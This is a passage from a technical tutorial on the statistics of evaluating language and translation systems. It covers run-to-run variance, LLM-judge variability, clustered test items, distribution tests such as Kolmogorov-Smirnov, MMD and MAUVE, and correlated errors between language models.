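The Chinese systems averaged 48.4 and 49.9 BLEU, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.4 between runs. The German systems averaged 18.5 and 18.7, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. The difference between single runs of the two German systems would therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, as large as the gap between their averages. If the scores are roughly normal, the system with the lower average would score higher in about one such comparison in five.

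Clark and colleagues then ran approximate randomization on selected runs. System B is the better one in both pairs:

| Runs compared | p, Chinese to English | p, German to English |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring run of A, low-scoring run of B | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Median run of each | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Low-scoring run of A, high-scoring run of B | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| Five random runs of each (95% range) | 0.001–0.034 | 0.001–0.38 |

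A researcher who had only one run of each system could therefore have found a highly significant improvement or none at all. Clark and colleagues recommend at least three runs of each system, and more when the expected difference between systems is small.

To test several runs at once, they pooled the outputs and swapped the two systems' translations of individual sentences. This probably still understates the uncertainty, because a lucky run tends to improve many sentences together and swapping them one by one separates those improvements. A stricter test would swap whole runs, but with three runs per system there are only 20 ways to assign the six runs to the two systems, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. With five runs per system there are 252 ways, and the minimum is 0.008.

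The scores of neural systems also vary between training runs. If this variation is twice the sampling error, as it was on the low-resource benchmark, the combined uncertainty is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 times the sampling error alone.

### Sampled outputs

For language models that pick their words partly at random, Miller separates the variance of the scores into two parts. Some questions are harder than others, which gives a variance between questions, V. The model also gives different answers to the same question, which gives a variance within questions, W. If the model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

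(V + W/K) / n

If the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Collecting four answers per question instead of one then halves the variance, but even unlimited answers would reduce it by only two thirds. Miller calculates that, when comparing two models on 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question from each model instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Correcting the slip changes these figures to 12.9 and 6.8.

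Wang estimated both parts from real models' answers. In paired comparisons, the variance from answers was usually larger than the variance from questions, so repeated answers helped considerably. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates the gap that two models near 50% accuracy need for significance:

| Comparison | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
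| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2–4 points |

With one answer, the paired comparison has only 50% power to detect a true gap of 8 points. It reaches 80% power at a gap of about 11 points. Wang's data consist entirely of answers that are right or wrong, so the balance between the two parts may differ for metric scores of translations or summaries.

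Miller advises against setting the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero, although this looks like a simpler solution. In the example above, a model that was right 60% of the time on a question would then always be right, and one that was right 40% of the time would always be wrong. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is the same as for one random answer and repetition no longer reduces it. Wang found a similar trade-off on a code reasoning benchmark, where the total variance stayed about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8.

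Outputs may vary between runs even at temperature zero. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites an experiment in which the standard deviation of accuracy across runs at that setting was up to nine points, because of the systems that ran the models.

Some leaderboards, such as Terminal-Bench 2.0 with its 89 computing tasks, base their error bars only on repeated runs of the same tasks, which leaves out the variance between tasks. According to Messing, Terminal-Bench's published intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. They separate none when they also include the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions).

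Whether the narrower intervals are wrong depends on the claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Repeated runs are enough to measure accuracy on the benchmark. According to *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider range. Readers of a translation contest normally care about new texts, so the error bar should include the variance between items.

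### Prompts and judges

An LLM judge's scores vary with the choice of model and the wording of its instructions, and adding test items does not reduce this variation. For example, if the gap between two systems has a standard error of 1 point from 400 items, and changing the judge typically moves the gap by 1.5 points, the combined standard error is √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8. Using four times as many items lowers it only to about 1.6, while averaging three judges on the original 400 items lowers it to about 1.3.

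Messing tested this on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. Three judges scored each match with five versions of the prompt, and Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the truth. With 100 matches, confidence intervals from a single judge and prompt had reasonable coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value). With 2,000 matches, the coverage of nominal 95% intervals fell to 78%, because they narrowed around that one combination's average instead of the truth. When the judges rated answers from 1 to 5, using all 15 combinations raised agreement with human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%.

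Judges mattered even more on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges rated 141 responses, and differences in how strict they were accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%, and interactions between judge and prompt another 12.4%. The wording of the prompt alone contributed less than 0.5%. These figures are for an average score, however, not for a gap between systems. In a paired comparison, a judge's strictness cancels out if it is the same for both systems, but a preference for one system's style does not, and Messing acknowledges that the analysis does not measure such preferences.

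Prompt wording can have a negligible or a very large effect on scores. In Messing's experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, four versions of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth version did not tell the model to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off before the answer. Counting these as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded that version because it no longer tested the same thing. An evaluator who had used only that prompt would have seen low scores, and a significance test would not have shown why.

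### Items that belong together

Segments from the same document are not independent, because a system that handles the topic badly may lose points on all of them. With m segments per document, the variance of the average difference grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)c

where c is the correlation between the score differences of two segments from the same document. Suppose that the 400 items come from 40 documents and c is only 0.1. The factor is 1.9, and the smallest detectable gap rises from 2.8 to 3.9 points.

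Miller compared standard errors with and without this correction for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, where 250 arithmetic problems appear in ten languages each, it was 1.88 times as large. On RACE-H, with only three or four questions per passage, it was 1.10 times as large. These figures are for the score of a single model. The correction is often smaller when two models are compared, because a passage that is hard for both has little effect on the difference between their scores.

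The *cluster bootstrap* makes a similar correction. It is a paired bootstrap that resamples whole documents instead of segments, so each resample here consists of 40 draws from the 40 documents and keeps every segment of each document drawn. For repeated outputs, inputs take the place of documents. Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026) recommends running every input three or five times if the budget allows, then resampling inputs with all their runs. Treating five answers to one question as five independent items would make the interval too narrow.

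A *hierarchical bootstrap* resamples at several levels, for example documents first and then segments within each document. It has to draw whole training runs and use the same draw for all the documents, because one run affects every output on the test set. With three runs, this still understates the standard error due to training by about 18%, because the bootstrap measures the spread of the runs around their own average. The UK's AI Security Institute offers an alternative called HiBayES, which fits a statistical model with separate levels for repetitions, questions and subject areas.

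The choice of unit of analysis can decide whether systems differ significantly. Neuhof and Benjamini used results for 15 models on MMLU, with 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 versions of the prompt, giving 570,000 answers per model. When they treated every answer as independent, all the models were clearly distinguishable. When they used the 57 subject averages instead, the intervals for several models overlapped. Using the 100 prompt versions as units gave nearly the same result as treating all answers as independent, because the models' relative performance varied more between subjects than between prompts. The subject-based analysis is the right one for claims about general knowledge, because those claims extend to subjects that MMLU does not cover.

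### Error bars from small test sets

Researchers disagree about when the normal distribution is a good enough approximation for an error bar. Miller considers it adequate for a large number of questions and regards the bootstrap as unnecessary except for complicated metrics or sampling schemes. Wang puts the limit at about 100 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against relying on the approximation with fewer than a few hundred, although they set no fixed limit. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation for large samples.)

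The normal approximation fails most clearly when the score is perfect. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the estimated variance is zero, so the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, another formula for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 test sets with 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The ordinary bootstrap also gave intervals that were too narrow. Wilson intervals had about the right coverage, as did Bayesian intervals, which start by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely and update on the results.

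The Wilson interval is sufficient for a single set of unrelated questions and takes no extra work. It does not apply to BLEU or to averages of metric scores, and the error it corrects is fairly small for test sets of 100 or more items. Coverage of 92.5% is much closer to the intended 95% than the 78% that Messing found when a single judge scored 2,000 matches.

The number of independent units can matter more than the number of items. In the simulations with grouped questions, even normal intervals with Miller's correction were too narrow for small test sets, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size. A translation test set with 2,000 segments from 20 documents could have the same problem, because it has only 20 independent units.

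## How can whole distributions of output properties be compared?

TGen's average metric score on the E2E test set was only 0.0010 higher than Slug's, but the two systems wrote noticeably different English. About 78% of Slug's sentences fell into the three simplest levels of an eight-level complexity scale, compared with 65% of TGen's. Scores against a reference do not isolate such differences. They would also hardly show that a system describes every restaurant in the same few phrases, which users would notice only after reading several descriptions. Evaluators therefore measure properties of the outputs themselves and compare the distributions between systems, or between a system and human writers.

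### Measures of complexity and variety

Length is the simplest property to compare. In the E2E Challenge, TUDA, a system with hand-written templates, averaged 31.0 tokens (words and punctuation marks) per description, and a neural system called Chen averaged 16.3. Human references averaged 24.4 when the organisers picked one at random for each input. Chen's descriptions were short largely because they left out facts.

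For sentence structure, the organisers used the *D-Level scale*, which ranks sentence types roughly in the order in which children learn to produce them. Covington, He and colleagues (2006), in *How Complex Is That Sentence?*, revised an older version that left some sentences unrated. Their version gives every sentence a level:

| Level | Structure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simple sentence | Where are you going? |
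| 1 | Non-finite clause as object, without its own subject | Try to brush her hair. |
| 2 | Coordination | He sang and jumped on the way home. |
| 3 | Finite clause as object, or equivalent | Remember where it is? |
| 4 | Non-finite clause as object, with its own subject | I saw him walking the dog. |
| 5 | Adjunct clause | If you like Japanese food, try the Vaults. |
| 6 | Complex subject | That he left puzzled me. |
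| 7 | More than one of these structures | I was sad, but I didn't want to tell him. |

Four people rated 37 sentences with both versions of the D-Level scale. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.93 for the new version and 0.86 for the old. An average D-Level treats the steps between levels as equal, but they are not. The Level 7 example is an ordinary ten-word sentence that reaches the top level because it combines a Level 1 structure with a Level 2 structure.

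The E2E organisers assigned the levels with a program that was correct for 93 to 94% of sentences in tests on newspaper text and children's speech. It may be less accurate on restaurant descriptions. Dušek and colleagues give "It is near the Bakers" as an example from the highest levels, although it is a simple sentence by the scale's definitions.

The traditional measure of vocabulary is the *type-token ratio*, the number of distinct tokens divided by the total number. It falls as a text grows because common words recur. The whole E2E data set has a ratio of 0.002, while BAGEL, an older set of 404 restaurant texts, has 0.101, even though the E2E vocabulary is more than four times as large. The *mean segmental type-token ratio* avoids this effect of length by averaging the ratios of 50-token segments, which gives 0.71 for E2E and 0.65 for BAGEL. *Lexical sophistication* is the proportion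 of distinct content words outside the 2,000 most frequent words of British English.

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable the words in a text are. If a word makes up a share p of the text, the entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all distinct words, in bits. *Next-word entropy* applies the same formula to the words that follow a given word. If "a" is followed by "restaurant" half of the time, and by "pub" and "café" a quarter of the time each, the entropy after "a" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The next-word entropy of the text is the average over all preceding words, weighted by their frequency. An entropy of h bits is equivalent to a choice among 2^h equally likely words.

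### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

Systems with different distributions can have the same average. A system that writes only Level 2 sentences has the same average D-Level as one that alternates between Level 0 and Level 4. In the E2E outputs, the system Gong wrote almost the same share of Level 6 and 7 sentences as the human references (16.9% against 17.5%), but only 0.4% of its sentences were at Levels 3 to 5, compared with 24.4% of the human ones.

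The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* compares two whole distributions. For each level, the evaluator calculates the share of sentences at or below it in both sets of outputs. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between these cumulative shares. Dušek and colleagues published the shares at Levels 0 to 2 and at Levels 6 and 7, which fixes the cumulative shares at two points:

| | At or below Level 2 | At or below Level 5 |
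|---|---|---|
| TNT2 | 79.64% | 94.78% |
| TGen | 65.12% | 90.98% |
| Gap | 14.52 points | 3.80 points |

D is therefore at least 14.52 points, and it could be larger if the biggest gap is at another level. For large samples of n and m sentences, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds

1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

With 630 sentences from each system, one per test input, the threshold of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is about 7.7 points. The largest gap between TNT2 and TGen is nearly twice that, and the p-value is about 0.000003. If the evaluator had decided in advance to look only at Level 2, a gap of about 5 points would have been enough. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold is higher because the test uses the largest gap across all levels.

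The figure of 630 assumes one sentence per description, but many descriptions have more. E2E references average 1.54 sentences, which would give about 970 sentences per system and a threshold of 6.2 points. Sentences in the same description are not independent, so the true threshold is probably between 6.2 points and the threshold for 630 sentences.

The formula also assumes a continuous measure, on which two values are never exactly equal, but D-Levels have only eight possible values. Arnold and Emerson (2011), in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Discrete Null Distributions*, explain that the standard test gives p-values that are too large for discrete data. In one of their examples, 25 random whole numbers from 1 to 10, the standard one-sided p-value is 0.92 and the exact one is 0.77. In another, the data are a 0 and a 1, and the hypothesis is that both values are equally likely.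 The fit is perfect, so D should be 0 and p should be 1, but R's standard function returned 0.5 for both.

Arnold and Emerson's corrected function compares one sample with a distribution that the user fully specifies. Comparing two systems involves two samples, and the correct p-value then depends on an unknown underlying distribution. For this case, they point to permutation tests, which shuffle the observations between the two samples.

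Dušek and colleagues cite Arnold and Emerson's test for their comparisons between pairs of systems. If they treated one system's distribution as known exactly, they ignored half of the sampling error. With 630 sentences per system, the significance threshold would drop from 7.7 points to about 5.4, and as many as three in ten comparisons between identical systems could appear significant. This would matter for borderline cases such as ADAPT and TUDA, which differ from the random human reference by 7.2 and 7.0 points at the two published levels.

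The random swapping that works for corpus BLEU would avoid all these difficulties, with D recalculated after each round of swaps. It does not assume continuous distributions, it keeps the sentences of each description together, and it accounts for both systems having described the same restaurants.

### The Bhattacharyya distance

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs values with an order. The *Bhattacharyya distance* does not, and so it also suits categories such as words. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of category i in the two distributions, the distance is

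−ln(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

Identical distributions have a sum of 1 and a distance of 0. Distributions with no category in common have a sum of 0 and an infinite distance. For TGen and TNT2, with the levels grouped into 0–2, 3–5 and 6–7, the sum is

√(0.651 × 0.796) + √(0.259 × 0.151) + √(0.090 × 0.052) = 0.987

and the distance is 0.013. This is a measure of size without a p-value. Two samples of 630 sentences from the same distribution would also have a distance above zero, on average about 0.0008 with three groups.

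The next table compares several systems with the random human reference. The gaps and distances are calculated from the published shares, so they would change somewhat if all eight levels were included.

| | Levels 0–2 | Levels 3–5 | Levels 6–7 | Larger of the two gaps (points) | Bhattacharyya distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random human reference | 58.2% | 24.4% | 17.5% | | |
| TR2 | 57.4% | 21.6% | 21.1% | 3.6 | 0.001 |
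| FORGE3 | 62.6% | 18.9% | 18.5% | 4.5 | 0.002 |
| TGen | 65.1% | 25.9% | 9.0% | 8.4 | 0.008 |
| Slug | 78.1% | 10.5% | 11.4% | 19.9 | 0.025 |
| Sheff1 | 26.2% | 32.5% | 41.3% | 32.0 | 0.061 |
| Gong | 82.7% | 0.4% | 16.9% | 24.5 | 0.108 |

Sheff1 has the largest gap in cumulative shares because its sentences are more complex across the whole scale, so the differences add up. Gong has the largest Bhattacharyya distance because its outputs almost lack a group that makes up a quarter of the human sentences, and a nearly empty group adds almost nothing to the sum of square roots. Dušek and colleagues, using all eight levels, also found Gong to be the furthest from the human references by this distance.

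### Complexity and diversity in the E2E Challenge

Most differences between systems in D-Level distribution were statistically significant. Sequence-to-sequence systems generally wrote more sentences at Levels 0 to 2 and fewer at Levels 6 and 7 than the others. Only FORGE3, which fills templates extracted from the training texts, did not differ significantly from the random human reference. TR2 uses the same method, and its cumulative shares at the two published levels differ from the reference's by at most 3.6 points, compared with 4.5 for FORGE3. TR2 still differed significantly from the reference, so its largest gap is probably at another level.

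FORGE3 matched human writers in sentence complexity, but crowd workers placed it 15th or 16th of 21 systems for quality and in the bottom two for naturalness. Slug came first for quality, although its share of simple sentences was 20 points away from the human share.

Before measuring diversity, the organisers replaced restaurant names with placeholders, since names consist mostly of rare words. They again compared the systems with one random reference per input. The full set of 4,693 references has 1,079 distinct tokens and the random selection has 542, so comparing with the full set would have made every system look repetitive merely because it wrote less text.

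| | Distinct tokens | Distinct three-word sequences | Next-word entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random human reference | 542 | 5,166 | 2.70 |
| TR2 | 399 | 4,687 | 2.60 |
| ADAPT | 455 | 3,567 | 2.09 |
| FORGE3 | 124 | 896 | 1.66 |
| ZHAW1 | 136 | 969 | 1.44 |
| TGen | 83 | 597 | 1.32 |
| Slug | 74 | 507 | 1.13 |
| TUDA | 57 | 143 | 0.71 |

With one exception, no system matched the random human reference on any of these measures. After a given word, the human writers in effect chose among 6.5 equally likely continuations, Slug among 2.2 and TUDA among 1.6. Lexical sophistication was 0.36 for the human texts and 0.33 for ADAPT, the highest-scoring system. The exception was TR2, which equalled the human texts on mean segmental type-token ratio, at 0.62. That measure is less demanding here because a 50-token segment covers only about two descriptions, so it cannot detect phrases that recur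 in every tenth description.

The human figures are based on references written by many crowd workers. One person describing 630 restaurants would probably repeat phrases too. TR2's diversity also comes from those workers, since its templates are their sentences with the details taken out. TUDA, which uses a small set of templates its developers wrote by hand, was the least diverse system.

Neural systems tend to use the most frequent phrasing unless their developers prevent it. ADAPT's developers added a step that first chooses some of the words for the description. This raised its diversity far above that of the other neural systems, but its accuracy was poor. Crowd workers judged that 51% of its descriptions conveyed the input completely and without additions, compared with 74% of Slug's.

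### Comparing whole texts

Two systems can have the same sentence lengths, D-Levels and entropy and still write differently. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the texts directly. It requires a *kernel*, a function that gives the similarity of two texts as a number. In the squared form that is usual in tests on text,

MMD = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

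If systems A and B draw their outputs from the same distribution, an output from A is on average as similar to an output from B as to another from A, and the result is close to zero.

A simple kernel for text counts the positions at which two outputs have the same word. Suppose that each system describes the same place twice:

- A: "It is a cheap pub" and "It is a cheap café"
- B: "This is one cheap pub" and "This is one cheap café"

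The two outputs in each pair match in four positions. The four comparisons between A and B have 3, 3, 2 and 2 matching positions, an average of 2.5. MMD is 4 + 4 − 2 × 2.5 = 3.

A permutation test then shows whether 3 is unusually large. There are three ways to divide the four outputs into two pairs, and the other two divisions give 0 and −3. The real division gives the highest value, so p is 1/3, the smallest p-value that four outputs can produce. With ten outputs per system, there are 184,756 ways to choose which ten belong to A, so p can be much smaller. When the outputs answer several prompts, the kernel counts only pairs of outputs for the same prompt.

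Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this test to check whether companies that sell access to a language model run the model they advertise. A provider can *quantise* a model, storing its parameters with lower numerical precision to save money, or add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the word choices that makes the text recognisable later. Both change the distribution of the outputs, and the customer may not know.

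In simulations, five models continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, with up to 50 tokens per continuation. With ten continuations per fragment, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of the same model. It always detected a swap to a different model, except between close relatives in the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. A kernel that counts only identical texts needs far more data, because two samples of 50 tokens are rarely identical.

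Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. For 11 of them, the outputs differed significantly from those of the published model. In one case, the distance was as large as that between the Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. The distance was only moderately related to performance. On a set of programming problems, it accounted for 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps between services. Some pairs of services had a large distance but almost the same accuracy, often because both failed nearly all the problems in different ways.

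Later work has qualified these results. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried the test against providers that secretly answer a random part of the requests with a cheaper model. For the smaller models, where the substitute was a quantised copy, power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, the rate at which the test wrongly reports a difference between identical models. The study also found large distances between instances of the same model, even at Together.ai, which had passed all of Gao and colleagues' tests, and attributed them to differences in the software that runs the models. The test correctly detected a difference in outputs, but this was not evidence that anybody had swapped the model.

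*DiFR* (2025) describes another way to audit a service. For each prompt, the audit draws one answer from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among them by its probability under the trusted model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. This method requires the trusted model's probabilities, whereas MMD needs only the texts.

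*AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to AI agents' choices of tools. Its kernel is 1 if two responses to the same prompt template choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Squared MMD then equals the sum of the squared differences in each option's share. The same formula works for any categories. For TGen and TNT2's three groups of D-Levels, it gives about 0.034 (0.021 + 0.011 + 0.001, with each term rounded). With enough samples, this kernel can detect any difference in the choices. The word-position kernel does not guarantee this, and inserting one word early in a text removes all the later matches.

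### MAUVE

MAUVE measures how closely a system's texts resemble human ones. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues designed it in *MAUVE* (2021) for open-ended tasks such as continuing a story, where no single reference can represent all the good answers. They distinguish two errors. A system may write texts that people would hardly ever write, such as endless repetitions, or it may never write some kinds of text that people do write.

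The usual way to quantify such errors is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions P and R, it is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over all categories, where p and r are a category's probabilities under P and R. It is zero if the distributions are identical and infinite if R gives no probability to a category that occurs in P. Suppose human texts divide equally into two types and the system writes only the first. The divergence of the human distribution from the system's is then infinite, and it would also be infinite if the system had missed only one type in a thousand.

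Pillutla and colleagues therefore compare both distributions with a mixture of the two. In the example, an equal mixture has shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The human distribution diverges from it by

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.14

and the system's distribution by ln(1/0.75) = 0.29. The negative exponentials of these numbers, 0.87 and 0.75, are the coordinates of a point (leaving out a scaling constant). Varying the proportions of the mixture turns the point into a curve, and MAUVE is the area under that curve. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart.

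Because real texts do not come sorted into types, MAUVE uses a language model to convert each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. It then groups the vectors from both sources into clusters, and the share of each source's texts in each cluster gives that source's distribution. In experiments with 5,000 generated texts per setting, larger models scored closer to human text, as expected. The researchers also report that MAUVE agreed with human judgements better than earlier measures of the same kind. The score depends on which differences the language model's vectors capture, although it changed little when the researchers used other vectors or clustering methods. MAUVE does not include a significance test, but evaluators can create one by shuffling the texts between the two sources.

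### What a significant difference means

If one of these tests rejects the null hypothesis, the two sets of outputs differ in the property tested, but neither set is necessarily better. MMD and the Bhattacharyya distance are symmetric, so swapping the systems does not change the result. Comparing each system with human texts can show which is closer to them, but being close to the human distribution is not the same as being good, as FORGE3 and Slug show. For example, a restaurant guide that people listen to in a car might well be better with simpler sentences than the crowd workers wrote.

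Most of these comparisons also ignore which output belongs to which input. If TGen had assigned its 630 descriptions to the wrong restaurants, nearly every description would be false, but its D-Levels, vocabulary and entropy would be the same. MAUVE scores computed on the descriptions alone would not change either. Gao and colleagues use MMD to compare only outputs for the same prompt, so it would detect the mix-up, but it would not show which system had made it.

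A non-significant result is also weak evidence of similarity. FORGE3's sentence complexity may differ from that of the human references by a few points, too small a difference to detect with 630 descriptions. Its vocabulary clearly differs, with 124 distinct tokens against 542 for the references.

With large samples, the problem is reversed. Two systems trained on different data, or with different methods, almost never have exactly the same distribution of anything, so the null hypothesis is practically always false and only the sample size decides whether the test detects it. The threshold for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences:

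| Sentences per system | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| 630 | 7.7 points |
| 10,000 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 points |

*Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) compared a million texts from each of several language models with a million Wikipedia passages. It used Kolmogorov-Smirnov and permutation tests to compare the distributions of length, vocabulary, function words and symbols. The researchers acknowledged that nearly all differences, even trivial ones, would be significant at this sample size, and offered the tests for people who can generate only a few texts. The informative results are therefore the sizes of the distances between the distributions. For example, one older type of neural network reproduced the human distributions of length, function words and symbols surprisingly well.

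One way to judge whether such a distance is large is to compare it with the distance between two sets of human texts for the same inputs. In the E2E data, the random selection of references differs from the full set by at most 1.0 point at the two published levels. The selection is part of the full set, so the two are somewhat more alike than independent samples would be. Even so, the distances for TGen (8.4 points) and Slug (19.9 points) are clearly larger than the variation from choosing one human writer's text over another's.

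## How alike are the systems' outputs, and what does that change?

*Inter-system similarity* is how alike two systems' outputs are on the same inputs. It matters for a ranking because only inputs where the outputs differ can show which system is better. MAUVE and most other distributional measures don't measure this similarity because they ignore which output belongs to which input.

The E2E organisers, Dušek and colleagues, used the five word-overlap metrics they already had to measure how similar the systems' outputs were. They replaced the restaurant names with placeholders. Then, for every pair of systems, they scored one system's outputs against the other's 630 outputs instead of the human references. This gave a matrix for each metric, with a row for each system used as the reference and a column for each system scored.

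### Why the matrix is not symmetric

For a coffee shop called Clowns, the system Sheff1 wrote "Clowns is a coffee shop near All Bar One" and added "with a customer rating of 3 out of 5." Sheff2 wrote "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One." With the names kept in and the full stops counted as words, the outputs have 19 and 9 words. They share eight words, five pairs, three triples and one quadruple, whichever output is the reference. But BLEU divides these counts by the number of word sequences in the scored output, and applies the brevity penalty only if that output is the shorter one:

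| Scored output | Reference | Precisions | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheff2 | Sheff1 | 8/9, 5/8, 3/7, 1/6 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Sheff1 | Sheff2 | 8/19, 5/18, 3/17, 1/16 | 1 | 0.19 |

Swapping which output is treated as the reference also swaps precision and recall, so ROUGE-L, which combines them, is symmetric only if it gives both the same weight. NIST and CIDEr normally use the reference texts to estimate how rare a word sequence is, so their weights also change with the direction. If two outputs are identical, BLEU is 1 in both directions, as it was for Clowns, where the system Zhang wrote the same sentence as Sheff1.

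### The E2E matrix

Dušek and colleagues averaged the five metrics because all of them showed a very similar pattern. The sequence-to-sequence systems generally had the most similar outputs, except for Chen and Sheff2, which differed because their outputs are very short. The four systems whose developers had tried hardest to vary the wording (ADAPT, ZHAW1, ZHAW2 and Slug-alt) were less similar to the rest, and the rule-based and template systems were clearly different from the others.

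Most outputs, especially those of the systems that learned from data, were much closer to each other than to a randomly chosen human reference. This comparison is fair because both sides use one reference text per input. Scoring against the full test set gives a system an advantage, because each input has more than seven human references on average. Some pairs of systems still scored higher against each other than against the full set. These were mainly systems with very similar designs, such as TGen, TNT1 and TNT2, which often wrote identical texts.

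The organisers attribute the gap to the tendency of systems trained on data to choose the most frequent phrasing, but two human references for the same restaurant would probably also differ a good deal. The organisers compared systems with each other and with people, but they would also need to compare people with each other to tell how much of the gap is ordinary human variety.

How much a system's output differed from the others' had little to do with its quality. TUDA, which uses hand-written templates, was among the best systems in the crowd workers' quality ranking, while FORGE3, which also uses templates, was near the bottom.

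### Do language models make the same mistakes?

The E2E systems mostly learned from the same restaurant descriptions, so their similarity is not surprising. Language models come from many companies and learn from different mixtures of data. Researchers have compared them mainly on multiple-choice questions, where counting matching answers is misleading. Two models that are each right on 90% of the questions must agree on at least 80%, even if they never miss the same question.

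Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from *error consistency*, a measure developed for comparing image classifiers with people. It uses the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Error consistency is the agreement beyond this, as a proportion of the most that was possible:

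(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Both are right on 72, each alone is right on 8, and both are wrong on the other 12. The observed share of questions that both get right or both get wrong is 0.84. Since each model is right on 80 questions, the share expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so error consistency is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

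This measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore replaced it with *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA), which keeps the formula but changes both terms:

- observed = the average over all questions of p₁(A)p₂(A) + p₁(B)p₂(B) + …
- expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × the average of 1/(number of options − 1)

Here p₁(A) is the probability the first model gives to option A, and a₁ is now the average probability it gives to the right option. If only the chosen answers are known, each has probability 1. In the example, suppose the models chose the same wrong option on 8 of the 12 questions that both got wrong, so they gave the same answer to 80 questions. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, and CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy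 would, and 1 is the maximum.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, the share of identical answers among the questions that both models got wrong. In the example it is 8/12, or 67%, against 33% by chance. They applied it to the published answers from two leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Expected by chance |
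|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

On Hugging Face, every pair of models agreed more than chance predicts, and on HELM 97.5% of pairs did. In a regression on the Hugging Face data, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement and a shared base architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more. On HELM, when both models are wrong, two that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree 13.5 points more often than two average models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

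Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

The weak point of all these figures is the baseline, which assumes that models are equally likely to choose any wrong option. Test writers usually try to include at least one plausible wrong answer, and models may converge on it without sharing any training data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that better models may choose some wrong answers because they are closer to correct. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably does not explain their trend. But an easy question can still have one very plausible wrong option.

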